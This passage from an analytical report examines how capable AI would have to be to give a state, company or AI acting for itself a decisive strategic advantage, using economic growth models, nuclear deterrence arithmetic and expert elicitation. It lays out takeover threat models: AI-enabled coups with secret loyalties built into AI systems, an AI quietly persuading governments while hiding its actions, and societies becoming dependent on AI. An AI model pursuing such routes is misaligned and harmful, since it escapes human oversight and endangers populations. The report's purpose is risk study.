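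The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, but the robots and the factories for the next generation would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that shuts out authoritarian countries.

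A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying, partly because, as Bostrom argues, a laboratory staffed by AIs has no employees for a rival to recruit. On that view, even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. Staffing the laboratory with AIs would stop leaks from it, but a customer could still take apart a robot to learn how to copy it.

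A company has a harder task. Forethought estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. Even a company that acquired $1 trillion of it, and had nine months before a competitor caught up, would need to double its capital every month to match that total. At one doubling a year, which is Forethought's estimate for the period soon after AI can do all human work, the company would need almost nine years. In a later note, Forethought said a company's success is more plausible than this suggests, because AI might first greatly improve its own software.

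### When a lead compounds and when it fades

All these arguments depend on whether a lead grows faster than rivals can erode it. Sytsma (2026) modeled this dynamic mathematically in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research institution RAND. He defined a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself until nothing the follower does can restore the balance.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader can be ahead in the quality of its AI, in how widely its economy uses AI, in the hardware that runs the AI, and in ordinary capital. Sytsma measured each lead as a logarithm, so zero means equality. While hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has worn off, two equations drive the contest:

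change in T = a × T + b × D

change in D = c × T + d × D

T is the lead in technology and D is the lead in deployment, meaning how widely the economy uses AI. The numbers a and d describe how fast each lead grows or shrinks by itself, and each is negative if its lead fades as the follower learns and copies. If a is −0.14, for example, a technology lead halves in about five years. The number b measures how much the leader's AI improves through use, and c measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

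The leads die away if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b × c. Sytsma identified two ways the leads could fail to die away. If better AI speeds up AI research so much that a is positive, a technology lead widens by itself, which is an intelligence explosion. But even when both leads would fade separately, each can add enough to the other to keep both from fading. Suppose that a and d are both −0.2, so a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the leads fade. If b and c are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the leads eventually grow by about 10% a year.

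Scarce hardware changes the contest, because a country can't use more AI than its chips and power stations can run. One might expect this to help the follower. But a richer leader can buy more hardware, run more AI, learn more from running it and become richer still. With ordinary capital adjusting quickly, this loop makes the lead grow if

b × m > a × (h + m)

Here m is how strongly a lead in income increases a lead in hardware, and h is the rate at which a hardware lead changes on its own. If a and h are both −0.2 and m is 0.05, b has to exceed 0.6. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment in ordinary capital delays a growing lead but doesn't reverse it.

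Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most of the numbers at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months, and he recorded how often its income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years:

| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but to less than 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
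| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In the runs where the lead grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, far short of dominance.

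These percentages depend on the inputs Sytsma chose, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. He drew the parameter *a* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which meant assuming an intelligence explosion in about five runs out of eight. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. A hundredfold gap therefore appeared in about 78% of the runs with an intelligence explosion and about 5% of the rest. These two figures are more useful than the overall average because a forecaster can weight them by how likely an intelligence explosion seems. Even the upper limit of 0.50 rests on rough guesses that automated research makes software improve four times as fast, that half of this improvement counts, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage stays with the leader. Sytsma presents the results as what could happen under different assumptions and says they aren't forecasts.

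The extreme outcomes also took a long time. According to the newsletter version of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

Sytsma tested whether the follower could use that time to prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader is five times as rich, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips and supply chains. The strongest version of this policy prevented the gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented it in 19% and under 1% of those cases, respectively. Acting earlier usually helped more than adopting a stronger policy.

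The main limitation of Sytsma's model for estimating the threshold is that he assumed the most important capability. In his main version, AI can replace people in every job and reliably does what its owners want. He showed that a decisive economic advantage is still possible if AI replaces people imperfectly, but he didn't estimate how capable the AI must be. He also left out alliances and war, and took no position on whether a decisive economic advantage would bring military dominance.

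### Half of the world's output against nuclear weapons

MTAIR's upper limit depends on that last step, and producing half of the world's output isn't enough to achieve it. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, according to Forethought, but they do not rule Russia or China.

A defender of the limit could reply, with some justification, that an alliance of dozens of governments isn't a single project, and that one owner could direct the same wealth much more effectively. But Russia, which produces only a few percent of world output, is protected mainly by its second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, rather than by the alliance's poor coordination. Even an enemy twenty times richer would not be safe from that retaliation.

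Owning assets also doesn't guarantee control of them. If a company owned half of the world's factories, the governments controlling the land could send soldiers to seize them, and the company would need its own army or enough influence to have the orders cancelled. A project's growth is hard to hide, too. At a growth difference of 1.0, a project takes about two years to go from 10% of world output to 50%, and during that time its rivals can tax it, embargo it or bomb it. MTAIR allowed for governments that stop a project from amassing power, but separately from the economic calculation. Forethought deliberately set aside military intervention.

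A safer upper limit would require nearly all of the world's output. For a project that starts with 0.1%, the number of years needed to reach 99% is 11.5 divided by the difference in growth rates, so a difference of 1.0 gives 11.5 years. A lead that large would give a much greater military advantage. Sytsma calculated that if a leader with 100 times the follower's income spent a tenth of that income on hardware, the follower would have to spend its whole output for ten years to match one year of the leader's spending. The leader might be able to build almost any defence that physics allows. Nobody knows whether that includes a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, so to make the limit certain, the forecaster must also require that the holder can prevent or survive a second strike.

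Such an advantage could still fade over time. Forethought expects growth to stop once technology reaches its limits, after which other countries would catch up. But a leader could make its advantage permanent by being the first to claim resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes (only about a billionth reaches the Earth). If the leader had 90% of world output and took 90% of the solar system's resources, other countries would have too little left to catch up.

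### What people can already do without AI

To set the lower limit, a forecaster looks for a capability that would surely be too little. Sotala's example shows how easily this can go wrong, because whoever controls a nuclear arsenal may need no AI capability to cause a catastrophe. Yet nobody with such an arsenal has come to rule the world, even with large armies and thousands of clever advisers.

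The example of the heads of nuclear powers therefore sets a modest lower limit on the capability needed. An AI that only did the work of a few thousand additional able officials, engineers and officers would not give a great power a decisive strategic advantage, because great powers have often hired that many people without coming close to one. A company with such an AI, or the AI acting alone, would be even further from one because it would start with far fewer resources.

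Human-level AI may be enough, because a computer can run many copies of it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computers that perform about 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies. An AI also works nearly five times as many hours a year as a person, so the copies would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. For comparison, the world has about 20 million full-time researchers. The lower limit therefore depends on the number of copies as well as how clever each one is.

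The same study is mainly about how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Davidson and colleagues consider AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They describe three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only them. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, which would pass it on to each new generation they built, until some of these systems ran military equipment. A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves.

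An AI's obedience may matter more than its intelligence for seizing power. Coup leaders today need people to carry out their orders, and soldiers often refuse. An army of robots that fought no better than ordinary soldiers, but never refused an illegal order, would remove that obstacle for whoever commanded it. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A president who already commands the army might therefore need much less capable AI than Davidson and colleagues have in mind, while a company that had to design its own weapons in secret would need much more capable AI.

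Control of one country is still far short of a DSA, since the new ruler would face the old one's rivals. Davidson and colleagues treat world domination as a further step, which a major power might take if it developed superintelligence. That power might stop other countries from building powerful AI, invent weapons as important as nuclear ones, grow faster than everyone else, or take the solar energy available in space. If the plotters controlled only one state, outsiders could stop them from making their rule permanent.

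A coup could make that further step easier. Forethought doubts that a democracy would forbid its companies to sell their best technology abroad, and a dictator with an obedient AI workforce would have less trouble doing so. But a country with a quarter of world output would still have to triple its output relative to the rest of the world's to reach half.

### How wide the interval is

Giving the holder a deadline makes the upper limit more concrete. Suppose the United States produces a quarter of world output and has seven months, its average lead on Epoch AI's scores, before China has equally good AI. To reach 99% of world output in that time, the United States would have to double its output relative to everyone else's about eight times, or once every 26 days. A company that started with 0.1% and had four months would have to double its relative output every week. Economies have recently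 doubled about every 30 years. Forethought thinks that doubling in a matter of weeks may be possible at the limits of technology, so this upper limit is close to the fastest growth it considers plausible.

| What the AI can do | Is it enough for a DSA? |
|---|---|
| The work of a few thousand able people | No, for any holder |
| The work of ordinary soldiers and officials, with complete obedience | Perhaps enough to seize one country, but unlikely to be enough for the world |
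| Better work than the best experts, in millions of copies | Unknown |
| Run an economy that doubles every year | Unknown, and on economic growth alone only if the holder stays ahead for many years |
| Run an economy that doubles every few weeks, and prevent or survive a second strike | Yes, if the holder can also keep others from copying or stopping it |

Nearly every AI that people argue about falls between the first row and the last. Even within the third row, estimates of the number of copies differ by a factor of 10,000. The rows also share no common scale, so there is no midpoint between the limits to use as a best guess.

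The lower limit also deserves more trust than the upper limit, because it rests on what great powers have failed to achieve with the staff they had. The upper limit is certain only because the forecaster has assumed there will be no nuclear retaliation. The economic arguments cover only one route to a DSA. An AI that could disable rivals' weapons might give its holder a DSA without adding to economic growth, and the threshold would then be far below the capability in the last row.

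## Working backwards from the defences that would have to fail

An AI that could disarm a nuclear power might give its holder a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) long before it made anyone's economy double every few weeks. To work out what such an AI would have to do, a forecaster can start with the obstacles and leave the AI until last:

1. List whatever stops anyone from dominating the world today.
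2. For each obstacle, ask what would remove it.
3. Estimate what technology that would take, and how much of it someone would have to build.
4. Ask how capable an AI would have to be to supply what is missing.

People who start with the AI can easily skip the steps between its capabilities and a decisive advantage. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed two analysts of nuclear deterrence for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, and admitted that AI can seem as if it would "kind of magically solve everything". The three then discussed submarines, mobile launchers, missile defences and command networks one at a time, and most turned out to be harder problems than they sound.

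A state's obstacles would include other countries' nuclear weapons and armies, the large number of separate governments, and populations that refuse to obey a foreign ruler. A company would also face its own government, and an AI acting for itself would also face its developers.

Nuclear weapons deserve the most attention because, as Russia's security shows, they protect countries that are far poorer than their enemies. Sam Winter-Levy, one of Rodriguez's guests, gave the more extreme example of North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic strength, yet they can do little to make it give way on the issues it cares about most. He argues that this is because contests between nuclear powers depend less on who is stronger than on who cares more and will run a higher risk of nuclear war.

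### The nuclear condition

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence. The argument assumes that the winner would gain a "decisive military advantage" over states without superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think this could happen only if the AI caused an extremely rapid leap in military capability and also undermined other countries' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If the improvement were gradual, rivals could build their own AI or interfere with the leader's. The leader's advantage would also not be decisive if rivals could still deter it.

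They assume for the sake of argument that AI will meet both conditions, and conclude that a race would then be very dangerous for the countries in it, partly because a rival might attack the project before it finished.

A decisive military advantage is also narrower than a DSA. A state that had disarmed every rival would still have to make the disarmed countries obey, and the United States failed to do this in Vietnam despite having far better technology. But an actor that gained power without a military contest might never need to overcome nuclear retaliation. The nuclear condition therefore applies to every route that other governments would recognise as an attack.

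Mutual deterrence rests on several assumptions, which *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sorts into three groups. At least one of them has to fail before anyone can safely attack a nuclear power:

| What deterrence needs | What would remove it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders can order retaliation, and would | Cutting them off from their forces, or leaders whom nobody expects to retaliate | Backup networks, deep bunkers, orders written in advance |
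| Enough weapons survive the attack | Destroying nearly all of them at once | Hidden submarines, mobile launchers, decoys |
| Retaliation hurts the attacker in a way it cares about | Missile defence, shelters, or an attacker indifferent to its losses | Large numbers of missiles, cheap decoys, other means of delivery |

Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate if the commander judges that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, designed to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected that the national command was gone.

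The last row of the table looks different if the attacker is an AI acting for itself. Such an AI might not care how many people died, but it would need computers and electricity. Rivals could perhaps deter it by threatening those, if they knew where it was running.

### Why destroying almost everything is not enough

Suppose that a country has n separate retaliatory systems, such as submarines and missile silos, and that the attacker has a chance q of neutralising each one. If the outcomes are independent, then

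chance that none survives = q^n

For a 95% chance that none survives, q has to be the nth root of 0.95:

| Retaliatory systems | Chance needed against each one | Chance that none survives if the attacker has a 99% chance against each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.990 | 95% |
| 20 | 0.9974 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.9995 | 37% |
| 300 | 0.9998 | 5% |

If misses are independent, an attacker must miss no more than one time in 2,000 to have a 95% chance of destroying all 100 systems. Rodriguez imagined an attack that destroyed 295 of 300 missiles. On the same assumption, an attacker who expects that result has less than a 1% chance of destroying all 300. A single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

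How much this matters depends on what losses the attacker would accept. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States, whereas American governments have long favoured "damage limitation" because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. An attacker who wanted a 95% chance that no more than five of 100 systems survived would need only about a 97.4% chance of success against each. That allows a failure rate about fifty times higher than if the attacker wanted the same chance that none survived. A bid for a DSA would be harder than these examples suggest, though, because disarming one nuclear power would warn the others. The attacker might have to deal with all of them at once.

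Missile defence could make up for some of the missing precision. If each system is a single missile, an attacker could reach 0.9995 by destroying 99% of the missiles and shooting down 95% of the rest. But according to Winter-Levy, a system the United States is considering would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

### Weapons that fail together

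The formula assumes that each system fails independently of the others. But real weapons often share a design, a communications network or a supplier, so a single flaw might disable many of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that 100 systems share a flaw that lets an attacker disable them all, and that otherwise the attacker has a 90% chance against each one independently. The attacker's chance against any particular system is then 93%. Treating the systems as independent would give a chance of 0.93^100, or about 0.07%, that none survives. The true chance is about 30%, roughly 400 times higher. The error would be small with only five systems, where the estimate would be 70% and the true chance 71%.

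Shared flaws are therefore the most plausible way around the completeness problem, and a capable AI might be good at finding them. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), all affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggest that the United States protect itself by keeping a wider variety of weapons. They are not sure that anyone can modify today's nuclear forces to remove every weakness an AI might find. But the country has designed weapons that it never deployed, which "do not suffer the same defeat mechanisms". Having some of these ready would make it less likely that one discovery could defeat the whole arsenal, though it could start an arms race.

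A single mistake by the attacker can also affect many targets. If an AI has misunderstood how a rival hides its launchers, it may be wrong about all of them. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real targets to find such mistakes, because the rehearsal would look like the start of a war. Nikita Lalwani, Rodriguez's other guest, asked whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. Suppose the AI gives the strike a 99% chance of success, but the president is only 90% sure that the AI understands the problem and assumes the strike will fail if it doesn't. The president's estimate is about 89%, and a better plan alone can't raise it above 90%. An AI acting for itself wouldn't have to convince a president, but it couldn't test its plan either.

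Rivals can also use AI to mislead. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may help deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine". If he is right, better AI on both sides could make a disarming strike harder.

### A century of science in ten years

Many of these difficulties might disappear if the attacker had technology from decades in the future. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, illustrates this with submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for much of this century. Before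 the last of them first went to sea, sensing technology would be fifty years ahead of where it would otherwise have been when the class retired.

Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and avoid predicting whether or when it will happen. They also list possible advances in stealth, codebreaking and energy storage that could disturb deterrence. None of their interviewees expressed confidence that they could predict the future of AI and security.

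Lalwani and Winter-Levy, who discussed the same problem in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, are more sceptical that AI will end mutual assured destruction. The ocean is huge and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater. Threatened countries would also respond, often cheaply, for example by building decoys, covering roads with netting, or driving their mobile launchers faster. A country doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to do any of this.

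Winter-Levy reduces the disagreement to two speeds: how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage, and how fast the threatened states adapt. If the attacker's advantage grows faster than those states adapt, there is a dangerous period. Something similar happened from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines and the Soviet Union was slow to respond. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of water to reach the open ocean. But the American advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike, which would have required destroying every weapon at the same moment, not just tracking many submarines.

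A window of vulnerability is more dangerous if rivals can't tell that it has opened. They would notice thousands of new undersea sensors or a huge missile defence system, but they might not notice an AI getting much better at interpreting data its owner already collected. Forecasters should therefore ask how much of each route to a decisive advantage would be visible to rivals, and for how long.

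If a rival took the lead, the United States would be slow to change its forces. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. On the assumptions of the submarine example, the rival's sensors would make a century's worth of progress in that time. A country could deploy decoys and netting much sooner, so its safety might depend on whether these simple measures still worked against very advanced sensors.

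### Whether AI removes the bottlenecks

Intelligence can speed up only the part of the work that intelligence does. If f is the share of a project's time that AI can accelerate, and s is how many times faster it makes that share, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a weapons programme lasts ten years, with six years of design, analysis and paperwork and four years of construction and field tests. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, the programme still takes just over four years, so it is about 2.5 times faster overall. An infinitely fast AI would do hardly any better. A tenfold speed-up would be possible only if construction and testing took no more than one year of the original ten.

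People who expect AI to remove this bottleneck argue that better predictions can replace slow experiments. Generous and colleagues give two examples. In competitions to predict the shapes of the most complex proteins, accuracy rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that pace, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold soon achieved. Another AI system found nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year.

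These are real reasons to expect faster research, but someone still has to make the predicted compound, build it into a sensor and test whether the sensor works at sea. Pruet and colleagues report wide disagreement about how AI will affect the pace of science as a whole. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials research into 25 years. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could even slow science down, if better predictions let researchers keep using flawed theories for longer.

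The strength of the bottleneck argument depends largely on how easily someone can check an answer. Generous and colleagues estimate that a team of mathematicians might spend a year and about a million dollars on one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so the search would be worthwhile even if almost all of them were bad. Nobody can test a disarming strike this way, because the only complete test is an actual war. The argument is therefore weak for codebreaking and strong for most routes that end in an attack on a nuclear power.

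Armies also have to learn to use what they build. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's impact on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. AI could help rewrite plans and train officers, but leaders who fear a nuclear mistake may still insist on moving cautiously for years.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the best argument on the other side. He thinks deterrence has survived because disarming a nuclear power costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that would stop it costs $10 million, so a country can overwhelm its enemy's defences by building more missiles. If AI cut the leading country's price for an interceptor to $100,000, the lagging country could still build more missiles, but each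 would cost it more than the leader paid to stop it.

Pimpale's numbers don't quite support that reversal. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but the interceptor's cost would have to fall a hundredfold to go from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and cheap decoys would still give the missile the advantage.

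Even a tenfold cut is ambitious on the evidence he gives, which comes from the accounts of two American launch companies. Research and development made up 28 to 48% of their spending, administration 21 to 22%, and production and launch services the remaining 31 to 51%. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total costs would fall only to between about a third and a half of their current level. To bring the total down to a tenth, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs by about 70 to 80%.

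Pimpale anticipates this objection, arguing that many of these remaining costs are also intellectual labour, such as designing and certifying components, and he has not counted any savings from better robots. A leader also might not need to reverse the ratio, because a country much richer than its rival could win an arms race in which both sides paid the same price. But building thousands of interceptors would take time, and the rival could see it happening.

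On balance, the bottlenecks make a sudden disarming strike by a newly built superintelligence unlikely, at least against a large and varied arsenal. They protect much less if the leader stays several years ahead, because the need to build factories and run tests delays an attack but doesn't prevent it. How capable the AI must be therefore depends on how much time the leader has. An AI too weak to invent a completely new way of finding submarines might still be enough for a country that could spend ten years covering the oceans with sensors.

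### Whether killing is harder than ruling

In 2025, researchers at RAND applied the same backward reasoning to human extinction instead. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, disease or climate change, setting aside whether it would want to. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

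They judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They could not rule out the other two methods, although both would be immensely difficult. Overall, they concluded that an AI would fail unless it had four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without people.

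An AI that rules people doesn't need the last of these, since it can leave people alive to maintain the power stations. In that respect, gaining a DSA might require a less capable AI than causing extinction would. But the AI also needs the survivors to obey it, which can be the hardest part of a conquest.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI might take control first and kill people later. People would probably never regain control, so the AI could take as long as it wanted. This is a good objection to treating the obstacles in RAND's study as permanent protection. It also means the study can't settle how hard a DSA would be to gain, because in that scenario the AI gains its DSA before it meets any of those obstacles.

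### Routes without a war

Nuclear weapons can deter an attack only if the victim realises someone is attacking. Generous and colleagues count the loss of confident attribution (knowing who was responsible) as a separate way deterrence could fail. A government that followed bad advice from its own AI might never realise there was anyone to retaliate against.

Open pressure would probably not be enough. Winter-Levy said that sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns have an extremely mixed record of coercing nuclear powers, "to put it very generously". Persuasion is different because it makes the target want what the holder wants. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists social engineering among the routes that might be sufficient by themselves.

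The completeness problem also applies here, but less severely. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If an AI had a 30% chance of winning over each government and could try only once, its chance of winning over all nine would be about one in 50,000. But a persuader can often try again, and with ten attempts at each government, its chance would rise to about 77%. If each failure also carried a 5% chance of exposing and ending the whole campaign, its chance would fall to about 32%. Apart from the number of countries, these figures are invented, and the calculations treat the attempts as independent. Patience and secrecy may therefore matter more than brilliance on this route, whereas a disarming strike has to work almost perfectly the first time.

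An AI might also outplan governments without persuading them of anything. Pruet and colleagues describe traps that look attractive at first and turn bad only several decisions later. A government that can see six decisions ahead will avoid a trap that turns bad at the sixth decision, but not one that turns bad at the seventh. A small improvement in the AI's planning could therefore cause a sudden jump in what it can do. It isn't clear how many such traps exist in real politics, where chance events can spoil a long plan.

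Sotala's gradual route, in which people hand over tasks until they can no longer manage without AI, needs no deception. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats gradual and sudden loss of control as separate risks and maps each one, step by step, from the first hazard to the final harm.

On this route, a forecaster can ask how long each essential service would keep running if its AI stopped or refused to cooperate, and how long people would need to replace the AI. A hospital that could go back to paper records within a day isn't very dependent on its AI. A country whose electricity grid would fail in an hour, and whose engineers would need two years to learn to run it again, has given a great deal of power to the AI or whoever controls it.

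Dependence on AI produces a DSA only if one holder controls most of the AI. A world that relied on twenty competing suppliers might be fragile, but no single supplier would control it. Governments could also send soldiers to take over a company's data centres, unless they depended on that company to command the soldiers. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear powers that trust their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack to be less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. If that also applies to relying on AI in general, the weaker nuclear powers would probably become dependent first and the best-protected ones last.

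Nuclear planners can count the missiles an attacker must destroy. It is much less clear how persuasive an AI must be, or how much work it must take over, because nobody can say how many officials would have to trust it before it controlled a government.

### Several routes, each with several steps

A holder needs only one route to work, but it has to complete every step of that route. The chance of completing a route is

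P(route) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

If the routes are independent and the holder can try them all, the total is

P(any route) = 1 − (1 − P(route A)) × (1 − P(route B)) × (1 − P(route C))

Here are invented numbers for one particular AI and holder. Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps in its row have succeeded:

| Route | Steps | Chance of the whole route |
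|---|---|---|
| Disarming every rival | Find the weapons (20%), build what the attack needs (50%), act before rivals adapt (50%), make the disarmed countries obey (60%) | 3% |
| Persuasion | Be persuasive enough (40%), reach every nuclear government (30%), stay unnoticed (30%), keep their obedience (50%) | 1.8% |
| Dependence | Governments hand over essential work, including military command (40%), one holder controls nearly all of it (20%), nobody can take it back (50%) | 4% |

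No single route has more than a 4% chance, but together they give 8.6%. Splitting a route into more steps tends to lower its estimate, and adding routes raises the total. A forecaster can therefore push the estimate down by listing twenty steps and giving each one 90%, which comes to 12%, or push it up by thinking of more routes.

The most common mistake with steps is to estimate each one's probability without assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a route has five steps and the AI has a 50% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the AI has about a 3% chance of completing the route. But we may be uncertain about how well the AI plans. Suppose it is equally likely to be an excellent planner, with a 90% chance at every step, or a poor one, with a 10% chance. Each step considered alone still has a 50% chance, but the whole route now has about a 30% chance, because an AI that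 completes the first step is probably an excellent planner.

Routes can be connected in the same way. If a single ability decides whether all three routes in the table succeed, the total chance of success could be as low as 4%, the chance of the most likely route. It can't be higher than 8.8%, the sum of the three. The holder may also have to choose between routes, because a country that fails to disarm its rivals is unlikely to get a chance to persuade them afterwards.

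Partial successes could also combine into a route that isn't in the table. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* traces AI risk to interactions between fields such as cyber operations and nuclear stability, not to any one field. Winter-Levy suggested, for example, that a cyberattack that couldn't disable a nuclear command system might still delay its response. The delay would be useless alone but could help an attacker who was also hunting for mobile launchers. A forecaster should list combinations like this as separate routes, each with its own steps.

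To estimate the threshold, the forecaster repeats the exercise for more capable AIs until the total reaches the required probability. The total for the AI in the example is 8.6%, far below a required probability of 50%. The exercise also shows which abilities matter most. In the disarming route, finding the weapons is the least likely step. If the AI were certain to find them, the route would be five times as likely to succeed, whereas certainty at any one of the other steps would at most double the route's chance.

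### Technologies nobody has listed

A forecaster can only work backwards through routes that someone has thought of. If the list omits a route that would work with a weaker AI, the estimated threshold will be too high. The list of defences may also be incomplete, which would lower the estimate.

Pruet and colleagues mention several important advances that came as a surprise, including quantum algorithms for breaking encryption, the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and capable generative AI. Some discoveries stay secret. The British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, years before anyone described it in public. An outsider's list of technologies from that period would have left it out.

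One way to allow for the gap is to count how many later breakthroughs were missing from old lists of expected technologies. If the lists had left out a third of them, a total of 8.6% for the known routes would suggest about 13% overall. This estimate is crude because it assumes that unlisted technologies are about as dangerous as listed ones and that AI will surprise people about as often as human researchers did.

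The second of these assumptions is probably too optimistic if research speeds up greatly. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* predicts that early superintelligence will begin with technologies that people would otherwise develop within 20 to 50 years, and that its holder will use the first route that works, for fear that a competitor will catch up. At ten times the normal pace of science, that work would take two to five years. After that, much of what the AI invented might not be on any list that people could write today. As Generous and colleagues point out, no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents working together on a supercomputer could discover.

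## Asking experts and playing out scenarios

Forecasters who divide a bid for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) into steps have to estimate a probability for each step, but they can't measure most of these probabilities. For example, they can't test whether a disarmed government would obey, or how soon a navy would notice that a rival could find its submarines. They therefore ask experts, or have people act out the contest and watch what they do.

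### What an expert can add

Many people know about some part of a bid for a DSA. A submarine officer knows how submarines have been detected, and a diplomat may know which governments gave in to threats and why. Some of this knowledge is secret or was never written down. Experts can also give reasons, which other people can check even when they can't check the conclusion.

AI researchers are the usual people to ask, but much of this question is outside their expertise. They may know how well a model writes code but not how China hides its missile launchers. Those running a panel should therefore recruit from several professions and ask each member mainly about the steps they know, though how to combine the answers is a separate problem.

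### How to ask for a threshold

Before anyone answers, the organisers should specify who or what would hold the advantage, who its rivals would be, and the other conditions of the threshold. They should also ask separately when an AI of a given capability will exist and whether that capability would be enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Someone who says that such an advantage is unlikely by 2035 may expect AI to improve slowly, or may think that even a very capable AI would fail to gain one.

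Small changes in a question's wording can shift experts' forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, describes a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers two similar questions. The median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

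The organisers can look for such inconsistencies by asking each question in both directions. Suppose an expert says that an AI able to break into 80 of 100 replica government networks would give the United States a 50% chance of success. Later, the organisers ask how many networks the AI would have to break into for a 50% chance, and the expert says 95. The organisers should give the expert a chance to reconcile the two answers before anyone uses either number.

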